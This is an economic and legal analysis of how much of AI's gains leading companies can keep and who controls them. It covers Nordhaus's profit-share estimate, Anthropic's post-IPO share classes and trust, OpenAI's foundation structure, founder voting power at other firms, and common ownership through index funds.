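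A company can reinvest the gains from its AI only if it keeps them. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2005) estimated how much of the benefit of new technology went to the businesses that introduced it, using data on the US economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profit margins should rise with productivity if innovators keep the savings from better methods, but prices should fall instead if competition makes them pass the savings on. Nordhaus derived equations to estimate these extra profits and found that producers had kept only a tiny fraction of the gains. In a 2004 version of the study, he put it at about 2.2 per cent.

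He got this figure by combining two estimates. Innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gains at first, and this share then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as others caught up. A simplified formula gives much the same answer:

$$s = a \times \frac{r}{r + \lambda}$$

Here $a$ is the share an innovator keeps at first, $\lambda$ is the rate at which that share fades, and $r$ is the discount rate, which makes later gains count for less. With $a$ at 0.07, $\lambda$ at 0.20 and $r$ at 0.09, the innovator keeps about 2.2 per cent of the total.

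Davidson's company would have no competitors, unlike the average innovator in Nordhaus's data. If a monopolist kept half of the gains for ever ($a = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0$), its share would be 50 per cent. But if it began with half and its profits from each advance then halved every six months, it would end up with only about 3 per cent. A monopoly therefore raises the company's share a great deal only if it lasts, and leads in AI have so far lasted for weeks or months.

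A reasonable guess is that a monopolist could take half of the possible gains. In the simplest textbook case, with one price for everybody and almost no cost per sale, it gets half, its customers get a quarter, and the last quarter is lost because the price is too high for some people who would have benefited. A company that knew how much each customer could pay might take more.

Even an inferior competitor sharply lowers the price a leading AI company can charge. If the best AI saves a factory $100 an hour, a monopolist can charge almost $100. If someone then publishes an open model that saves $80 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, the factory would gain $79 an hour by using it. The leader could then charge at most $21, even though its own product is as good as before.

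A small share of an enormous gain could still make a company very rich. If AI doubled world output and the company kept 2.2 per cent of the extra $100 trillion, it would earn $2.2 trillion a year, far more than any company ever has. At that rate, it would need about 180 years to buy $400 trillion of capital, or eight years if it kept half of the gains.

### Who earns the profits from AI

So far the largest profits have gone to the companies that make chips. In the financial year ending January 2025, the chip designer Nvidia had revenue of $130 billion and kept 56 per cent of it as net profit, about five times the average rate for large US companies, according to Gertz and Kilcrease. Its chips were scarce, and customers could not easily get them elsewhere. Nvidia's margin may not last, since other designers had about a third of the market by the end of 2025, and Google and Amazon make chips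 for themselves. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, sell a more uniform product. They have earned good profits from their size and access to finance, but nobody yet knows whether the new AI data centres will be profitable.

Companies that develop AI models have had more trouble keeping what they earn. They spend heavily on training a model and then have only a few months to profit from it. Gertz and Kilcrease also cited research showing that the price of using a leading model had stayed about the same while quality improved dramatically, so customers have received much of the benefit. This fits Nordhaus's finding, although the AI industry is too young for anyone to calculate a comparable percentage.

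Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. That was about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the previous quarter. Some of this was an investment in future models, since it paid for research rather than for serving customers. Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of 15 per cent of revenue, which became a small loss after counting staff shares and charitable donations. OpenAI was further from making a profit that quarter, with revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

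The two companies were also competing on price. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively, and its revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 47 per cent, from more than 140 per cent in the quarter before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But the cuts did not bring OpenAI lasting growth. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its results for the quarter were almost 20 per cent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Neither company seems able to raise prices without losing business to the other.

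These losses are weak evidence of what a monopolist would earn. Both companies are spending to grow, and Gertz and Kilcrease noted that documents for investors projected profits from 2028 for Anthropic and 2030 for OpenAI. If one of them eliminated its rivals, it could charge customers more. It could also pay suppliers less, because Nvidia and the cloud companies would have only one large AI developer to sell to.

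A developer could also keep its best AI private and use it to make money directly, by trading shares or designing drugs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek began as a side project of a firm that used AI for trading. The company would not risk having its model copied through sales, or have to share the gains with customers who rented the AI. But trading profits depend on other people's mistakes, which are limited, and a company that designs drugs still has to test and manufacture them. The more industries it enters, the more physical capital it needs.

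### From present revenue to half of the world's capital

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), or $68 billion a year at that pace. This is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. The company's actual share is smaller still, because world output counts only the value a company adds, after subtracting what it buys from other firms. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47 per cent every quarter, it would equal half of today's world output in a little over four years. But the growth rate had just fallen by about two-thirds in a single quarter, so there is no good reason to expect 47 per cent growth to last that long.

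The company looks much closer to Davidson's starting point when measured by its stock market value. At the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That figure includes shares the company may have to issue later. Counting only existing shares, it was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Apple, the most valuable company, was worth $5.1 trillion.

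None of these figures can replace the $1 trillion in Davidson's calculation, because his figure measures machines that can build other machines, not investors' hopes for future profits. Anthropic's accounts show how differently the two can change. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of this, $94.3 billion involved no cash payment or factory closure, and arose mainly because a rise in the company's own valuation made the convertible notes it had sold to investors more valuable.

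The cash Anthropic raised is a better guide to what it could build. Its share sale and the private placements planned alongside it came to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Even if the company had spent all of this on self-copying machines, their value would have had to double almost 12 times to reach $400 trillion. Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, as Anews reported, but only about $70 billion of that was due within a year, and a company does not own the data centres it rents. Data centres also cannot build more data centres without a great deal of other machinery.

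A company might try to buy existing assets instead of building new ones. This needs less capital, because each asset it buys also reduces what everyone else has. The company would need to buy only $200 trillion of the world's $400 trillion in assets to own half. But at $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital, this would take two centuries. Prices would also rise as owners realised what the buyer was doing, and the last owners to sell could ask for almost anything.

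A company with a very high valuation could buy assets with its own shares, which might be much faster. Suppose investors value an AI company at $100 trillion and it issues enough new shares to buy $100 trillion of factories, mines and power stations. The company would then own a quarter of the world's physical capital, but the sellers would own half of the company. If it kept doing this, it could come to own most of the world's productive capital while its original shareholders became a minority. Its founders could stay in charge if the sellers accepted shares without votes.

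## Who controls the leading AI companies

Founders can keep control of a company while owning very little of it. This matters when a company funds its growth by issuing shares, because new shares usually dilute existing shareholders' voting power.

### How founders keep the votes

The shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and vote on mergers and changes to its charter, which sets out the rights of each kind of share. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so controlling a company mostly means choosing a majority of its board.

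Founders most often keep control through shares that carry extra votes. If their shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, they need only about 9.1 per cent of the shares for a majority. They can lose that majority if the company issues more voting shares. A founder with 10 of 100 shares would have 53 per cent of the vote, but only 9 per cent if the company issued another 900 ordinary shares to buy factories and power stations. The company can prevent this by issuing shares with no votes instead, or by giving the founders a special share that carries a fixed percentage of the vote, however many other shares there are.

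People with no claim on a company's profits can also choose its board. If the company has a nonprofit parent, that charity appoints its directors. The charity has no owners, so its board members usually choose their own successors, with oversight from a state attorney general. Trustees can also choose the company's directors if it gives them a share that carries that right but pays them nothing.

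A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This status doesn't change who holds voting power. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so the public gains no rights from it. In practice, the status mainly gives directors a defence for decisions that forgo profit.

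### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic uses nearly all of these devices. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under the final terms, it sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each and another $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies (Anthropic 2026). The total was $119.5 billion, up from the $107 billion first reported, because the underwriters took up their option to buy extra shares. About $117.6 billion went to the company, before fees, and the rest to its seven founders. WGCU reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price.

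The buyers got very little control for their money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, described five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders (Founder LLC) | No | 50.1% on general matters |
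| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |

The single Class F share decides most shareholder votes, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder's own Class A shares carry another 1.6 per cent of the vote, according to the Financial Express. If all seven founders agree, they have about 61 per cent of the vote, and the other Class A holders have about 39 per cent. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the founders together own only about 10 per cent of the company.

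A majority of Anthropic's seven founders decides how to cast the single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can commit its entire 50.1 per cent of the vote. The other three can oppose them only with their own Class A votes, and would lose even if every other shareholder joined them. If each founder instead controlled one-seventh of the Class F votes, three dissenters could join the other shareholders and win.

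Amazon and Google have put far more money into Anthropic than most of its voters have, but their Class N shares carry no vote. Shortly before Anthropic enlarged the offering, Asianet Newsable reported that an amended filing gave Amazon 14.7 per cent of the company's stock and Google 13.7 per cent. These holdings were 33.9 and 31.6 per cent of all Class N shares, which implies that about 43 per cent of Anthropic's stock had no vote. Amazon would own 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes into shares, but it chose to keep a cap on its holding. Class N shares generally become Class A shares, which can vote, when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Even if Amazon and Google sold all their shares, the buyers would only join existing Class A holders in sharing the same 49.9 per cent of the vote.

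Anthropic's founders do not choose most of its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors through its Class T share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. Its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, and the business ethicist Ewan Kingston gave only a qualified yes ("kinda") to the question of whether the trust really elected most of the board.

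As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the directors it elects can. If the four directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would dismiss him. The founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to prevent this, because the Class F share gives them no say over those four seats.

The founders may have another way to stop the trust. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the October filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together could overrule it. Before the filing became public, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust. The listing seems to have shifted the power to override the trustees from investors towards people who work at the company. If so, the trust can resist the founders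 only while a good part of the staff supports it or stays out of the dispute.

The founders' special share lasts until most of them have left. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If only three remained and a simple majority still decided, two people could direct half the votes. Once the share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace them, and would still face a board majority that the trust had chosen.

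### The other leading companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation is less independent of the business than it would be with a separate board.

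This arrangement may not last. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure prevented it from getting a good price for its shares. Anthropic's sale weakens that worry a little, since investors sought nearly seven times the number of shares available even though they could not win a vote.

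SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 with Elon Musk holding most of the votes. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have had shares that carry ten votes each since they went public. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin each have about a quarter of the vote, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide between them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the vote, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

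| Company | Who holds the profits | Who holds the votes | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders about 10%; Amazon and Google about 28%; staff, funds and the public | Founders 50.1% on general matters, plus their own shares; the trust elects four of seven directors | The board, with a majority chosen by the trust |
| OpenAI | In October 2025, Microsoft about 27%, the foundation about 26%, staff and other investors 47%; later funding has diluted these stakes | The foundation chooses the board | The board, and through it the foundation |
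| SpaceX with xAI | Musk is the largest holder, alongside staff, funds and the public | Musk has a majority | The board in form; in practice nobody without Musk's consent |
| Alphabet | Mostly funds and the public | Page and Brin have slightly over half together | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Mostly funds and the public; Zuckerberg about an eighth | Zuckerberg has about 60% | The board in form; Zuckerberg can replace it |

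Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman are therefore formally easier to remove than Musk or Zuckerberg. At all five companies, outside shareholders cannot remove the chief executive without help from the controlling shareholders or from a body that shareholders do not elect.

### A dispute over two trillion dollars

Suppose Anthropic gains a long lead and its directors decide to keep its best model off the market for two years because they are not sure it is safe. Outside investors believe this will cost the company $2 trillion in profits. The investors can try to outvote the directors, sue them or sell their shares.

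Outside investors in Anthropic cannot overturn a decision that the founders support, because they hold at most 39 per cent of the votes. They also have no say over the four directors whom the trust elects. A rival that bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the votes. Anthropic warned that its structure could make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

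The trustees would lose no money, and the founders perhaps not enough to change their minds. The founders' 10 per cent share of the loss would be $200 billion. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so $160 billion would fall on the charities and $40 billion on the founders, or less than $6 billion each.

Shareholders can easily sue, but they would find it hard to win. Delaware lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over how directors balance profit and purpose if they own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. But courts leave a business decision alone if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more discretion, since they can cite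 the purpose in the charter. Investors could also hardly claim that the company misled them, because, according to The Straits Times, it disclosed in the filing that decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

The investors would have a much better case if the founders were enriching themselves, such as by having the company license the model cheaply to a firm they owned. A court could then make the founders prove that the terms were fair. Even this protection has become weaker. Delaware changed its law in 2025 so that most such deals are safe from challenge if independent directors or the other shareholders have properly approved them. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, now lets listed companies bar anyone with less than 3 per cent of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's offering valuation of $1.77 trillion, a 3 per cent stake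 would be worth $53 billion.

Courts may also be too slow. In 2018 Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares in Tesla, challenged a pay award to Musk worth as much as $56 billion. A Delaware judge cancelled it in January 2024, and the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025. The case shows that a tiny shareholder can put a controller's fortune at risk, but it took more than seven years, while even GPT-4 held first place in Epoch AI's rankings for slightly less than a year. A court can freeze a merger within weeks while it hears the case, but it would be much less willing to order a company to release a model that the directors think is dangerous.

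Investors' remaining option is to sell their shares. Each can do this alone, though agreements stop some holders from selling for up to a year after the listing. But the price falls as soon as investors learn of the decision, so the seller takes most of the loss and avoids only later falls. Shareholders can't all leave, because every seller needs a buyer. Heavy selling puts some pressure on the directors, since a low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

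The investors with the most influence over an AI company might be those that have no votes but supply its computing power and sell its products. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and marketplaces run by cloud partners, including these two and Microsoft, brought in about 48 per cent of its revenue, the International Business Times reported. They could threaten to offer worse terms when contracts come up for renewal, which a pension fund with the same number of shares could not do.

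### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

Legal control is also less useful if the company can't run without people who disagree with those in control. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The board had the right to do so. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, investors had no votes, and the directors owed them no duty to increase profits.

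Altman returned five days after OpenAI's board dismissed him, and most of the directors responsible left. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributed this to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own employees, who held valuable stakes in a company worth over $80 billion. Microsoft offered Altman and any colleagues who followed him jobs in a new AI group, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. The directors had the power to keep Altman out, but doing so would have left OpenAI with almost no staff and given Microsoft, its main investor, most of its researchers.

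The threat worked because the staff were hard to replace, nearly all of them took the same side, and a company with plenty of computing power was ready to employ them. The dismissal also put the staff's own money at risk. If half the staff had supported the board, or if no rival had been able to hire them, the directors might have won.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients at the time that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's governing documents are different, but its trustees would face much the same problem. If four directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders and most of the engineers could refuse to work within days. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust, Anthropic's rules now give the staff a legal way to achieve what OpenAI's staff achieved by threatening to leave.

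### Protection for a mission or for the people in charge

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that investors would otherwise push it to take risks with other people's lives. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quoted him saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." An ordinary chief executive who gave up $2 trillion for safety could expect to lose the job, but Amodei could keep his if the trust's directors agreed with him. That has some value if a leading company may one day have to stop.

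The same votes would protect him if he wanted to go faster. The Class F share belongs to seven people, who have its 50.1 per cent whether they use it for safety, for profit or to keep their positions. This kind of control has gone wrong at Meta, where activist shareholders tried for years to raise policy issues about children's safety at annual meetings. They were asking for more caution, but the company pushed back, and Zuckerberg's votes protected him from them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times.

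The risk of concentrated control therefore depends on who has it. Anthropic's trust makes its structure less risky than Meta's, because outsiders with no financial stake can change most of the board. How much less risky depends on what the trustees know and whether they would challenge the company when they might lose. Mowshowitz thought that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The trustees would be a stronger check if they had their own technical staff and if the founders and employees could not overrule them.

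Giving ordinary shareholders more votes would not obviously serve the public better, because shareholders care about the value of their shares, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own none. But more votes would at least make the people who control these companies explain themselves to shareholders who could remove them.

### A company that no longer needs its investors

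Controllers who can win every vote still have to keep investors reasonably happy while the company needs their money, as Anthropic does. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. The money from the listing brings this to about $249 billion, or 28 per cent of the $895 billion it has committed to spend. Amodei has said he would also like to borrow, which would give lenders some influence over the company through the conditions of their loans.

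A company with a decisive lead might fund itself entirely from revenue. Its legal duties to shareholders would stay the same, but its leaders would no longer care much about the share price or have a strong reason to pay dividends. Anthropic has already said that it does not expect to pay any "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Courts rarely order companies to pay dividends. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), Michigan's supreme court ordered Henry Ford to pay shareholders about $19 million that he had wanted to keep in the business, but it let him build the huge new factory they objected to. The company was very profitable, and Ford had openly said that he cared about other things more than shareholders' returns, whereas a modern board would defend its data centres as a good investment.

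Shares in such a company would be worth only what investors expected its controllers to pay out eventually. If the profits were worth $20 trillion to whoever could direct them, and investors thought they had a one-in-four chance of receiving them, the shares would be worth about $5 trillion.

If AI companies needed fewer staff, they would lose another restraint, because employees would have less power to object. Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. If it succeeds, a walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened would do much less damage. That would help a board dismiss a chief executive, since research would continue without his supporters, but it would help him just as much if he refused to go and the AI systems obeyed him. The outcome would depend on who held the passwords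 and whether the data centres' operators obeyed the board.

Such a company would still need courts even if it needed nothing else, and its controllers might need them more than they realise. The founders' 50.1 per cent and the trust's four seats depend on the same courts as the investors' claim on profits. A founder who could ignore a court order to pay shareholders could also ignore the trustees' attempt to replace the board. But then the other six founders could not enforce their votes in Founder LLC either.

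## Who owns the shares, through funds and across borders

If an AI company gains a decisive lead and courts keep enforcing shareholders' claims, much of the wealth will go to people who never decided to invest in AI. They own shares through pension funds or *index funds*, which buy every company on a published list, roughly in proportion to its size. Many of these savers live outside the United States, so their gains also depend on how a foreign government treats their property.

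### From a saver to an AI company

Index funds could not buy Anthropic's shares until November 2026. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported that investors expected the company to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 soon after its listing. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that by the end of the year index funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer, according to Khaleej Times. That would be about 340 million shares, or 2.5 per cent of the company and slightly over 2 per cent of the votes. An index fund has to buy the shares in its index even if its managers object to the founders' control.

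Pension funds and university endowments can invest earlier through venture capital firms. One such firm, Menlo Ventures, had put about $1 billion into Anthropic and held a stake worth $14 billion before the listing, Asianet Newsable reported. If Menlo takes the customary 20 per cent of profits, its partners keep $2.6 billion of the $13 billion gain and its clients get the rest. An index fund might charge a few hundredths of a per cent a year, but the fastest growth may be over by the time it can buy shares.

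Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, have also bought stakes in AI companies directly. Singapore's GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that sum would have bought about half a per cent. GIC's stake is probably larger, because it first invested in 2025, when the shares were much cheaper. But it must be below 5 per cent, since Anthropic named Amazon and Google as its only significant shareholders. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it does not have to pick one of the three. Norway's fund mostly buys listed shares and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's stock market.

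The largest outside stakes belong to other technology companies. The Japanese group SoftBank owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Microsoft owned more than twice as much. Anthropic privately sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Microsoft and five companies that make or design chips (AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC). Google and Nvidia each bought about $10 billion. A saver who owns shares in any of these companies also indirectly owns a little of Anthropic.

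### What an indirect stake is worth

*Look-through ownership* is the stake a person holds in a company indirectly, through funds or other companies that own its shares. It equals the percentages along the chain multiplied together. A saver who owns 10 per cent of a fund that owns 10 per cent of a company has a look-through stake of 1 per cent.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's final prospectus. The stakes were down from 14.7 and 13.7 per cent in the earlier filing because Anthropic enlarged its offering. At $83 a share, they were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

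The three largest managers of index funds, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, are among the biggest shareholders in both Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their holdings change every quarter, but in recent years they have reported stakes close to 7.5, 6.5 and 3.5 per cent respectively. The table uses these round figures for both companies.

| Fund manager | Assumed share of Amazon and of Alphabet | Stake in Anthropic through Amazon | Stake in Anthropic through Alphabet | Total | Value at $83 a share |
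|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 7.5% | 1.10% | 1.01% | 2.10% | $23 billion |
| BlackRock | 6.5% | 0.95% | 0.87% | 1.82% | $20 billion |
| State Street | 3.5% | 0.51% | 0.47% | 0.98% | $11 billion |
| Together | 17.5% | 2.56% | 2.35% | 4.90% | $54 billion |

This indirect stake of almost 5 per cent gives the funds no votes at Anthropic, because Amazon and Google hold only non-voting shares. Even if those shares carried votes, the funds could not cast them. Amazon's shareholders can vote on who runs Amazon, for example, but its managers would decide how to vote its Anthropic shares. Profits do pass through to the funds, minus taxes and whatever each company keeps.

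The $54 billion belongs to the fund managers' clients, and a manager charging 0.03 per cent would earn about $16 million a year from it. If Anthropic's value rose to $20 trillion and nobody's percentage changed, the indirect stake would be worth $980 billion. Rich people own most of the shares, so this would not be spread evenly, but an even split among 100 million savers would give each just under $10,000.

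A single saver's exposure to Anthropic is small at present. A saver might have $100,000 in a fund with 4 per cent of its money in Amazon and 5 per cent in Alphabet. Based on Asianet Newsable's market values for the two companies, their stakes in Anthropic make up about 5.8 per cent of Amazon's value and 4.2 per cent of Alphabet's. The saver's indirect stake in Anthropic is worth about $440. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable, the saver would gain about $4,000, provided that losses in Amazon's and Alphabet's own AI businesses did not offset the gain.

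Amazon and Google have gained far more than any individual saver, at least on paper. They had invested roughly $51 billion in Anthropic, including Google's latest purchase, for stakes worth $308 billion at the offering price. Both bought notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon's notes convert only while its stake is at or below 12 per cent, a cap it could have waived for the listing. Google's stake is limited to 14.99 per cent.

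### How fund managers use their votes

The big fund managers have more influence over ordinary companies than they would if every shareholder voted, because many small shareholders never do. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that the three managers held about 20 per cent of the average company in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The managers cast about 25 per cent of the votes, and Bebchuk and Hirst expected that share to reach about 40 per cent within two decades. BlackRock and Vanguard have since let some clients choose how the manager votes their shares, which makes it harder to treat these votes as one bloc.

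These votes matter most at companies where nobody has a majority, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Index funds therefore have more say over the companies that supply AI developers with chips and computing power than over most of the developers, which founders or a foundation control. For example, the funds could support a new Microsoft board that wanted to change the company's terms with OpenAI, although they have rarely tried to run a company's business in such detail.

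Index funds also have little reason to spend much on overseeing a company. Suppose that a fund owns 7 per cent of a company and that better oversight would raise the company's value by $1 billion. The fund's clients would gain $70 million, but at a fee of 0.03 per cent the manager would collect only $21,000 more a year, too little to justify hiring even one AI specialist.

### Funds that own competing companies

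When the same investors own shares in several competitors, economists speak of *common ownership*. They worry that a company whose main shareholders also own its rivals has less reason to take customers from them. In the standard model, company *j* gives a rival *k*'s profits a certain weight compared with its own:

$$\kappa_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\beta_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\beta_{ij}}$$

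Here $\beta_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ik}$ are investor *i*'s shares of the profits of companies *j* and *k*, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is that investor's influence over company *j*. A weight of 0 means that *j* ignores its rival's profits, while a weight of 1 means that it values them as highly as its own, as if the two had merged.

Suppose a fund owns 10 per cent of each of two companies, and the rest belongs to thousands of small investors who each hold shares in only one of them. If influence matches votes, the weight is almost 1, because the fund is the only shareholder large enough to affect the calculation. This seems far too high for an investor with a tenth of the votes. Suppose instead that a founder owns another 10 per cent of company *j*, with ten votes per share. The founder has ten times as many votes as the fund and cares only about *j*, so the weight falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. If the founder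 can ignore the fund, the weight is 0. Common ownership should therefore affect founder-controlled AI companies less than companies with no dominant shareholder.

The best-known evidence comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied US fares from 2001 to 2014. They combined a government sample of one in ten domestic tickets with investors' quarterly reports of their shareholdings. For each route, they multiplied the airlines' market shares by weights like those above to calculate how much common ownership added to market concentration. The increase was about ten times the size that US antitrust authorities presumed harmful in a merger.

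Azar and his colleagues then compared changes over time on the same routes, and found that fares rose more where common ownership increased more. They estimated that fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. They also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which combined two sets of airline shares for reasons that had little to do with air fares. Fares again rose more on the routes where the deal increased common ownership most.

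Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The concentration measure combines ownership with market shares, and they found that the market shares produced the correlation with fares. An airline's market share also depends on its fares, so the measure can change without any change in ownership. The result was also sensitive to assumptions about how much control shareholders had over bankrupt airlines, and several large US airlines went bankrupt during the period. Pauline Kennedy and colleagues (2017) modelled airlines' incentives directly and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry (2021) argued that the findings of studies based on BlackRock's purchase might reflect effects of the financial crisis.

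None of these studies shows a fund manager asking an airline to raise its fares. Schmalz and others have replied that investors need only stop pushing executives to compete, for instance by approving pay that depends less on beating rivals. That is plausible, but the airline evidence is too disputed to support many conclusions about AI.

Stakes held by AI companies' own suppliers and competitors are a more immediate concern. Google gets 13.4 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's profit but the whole of each dollar from Gemini, its own AI model. So Google would lose money if Anthropic took business from Gemini, unless Anthropic's profit rose by more than $7.46 for every dollar of profit Google lost. If Anthropic took the business from OpenAI instead, Google would gain.

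Unlike an index fund, Google can also affect the result. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might prioritize their own needs or those of competitors they had invested in. The suppliers can see some of Anthropic's prices because many customers buy its models through them. Lichtenberg reported that Lina Khan, who opened a federal inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the ownership stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

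### Whether a diversified investor wants one winner

An investor who owned the same percentage of every AI company would not care which one won. If $1 trillion of value moved from one company to another, the investor's loss on the first would equal the gain on the second. Real index funds are not quite neutral, because they own a larger percentage of old listed companies than of new or private ones.

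For example, suppose that Anthropic takes $1 trillion of value from Microsoft, and that the three big managers' funds own 20 per cent of Microsoft. Their clients would lose $200 billion on Microsoft. They would gain about $49 billion through Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic, and at most $25 billion more if the funds held all the Anthropic shares that index funds were expected to buy. Even then, the clients would be about $125 billion worse off.

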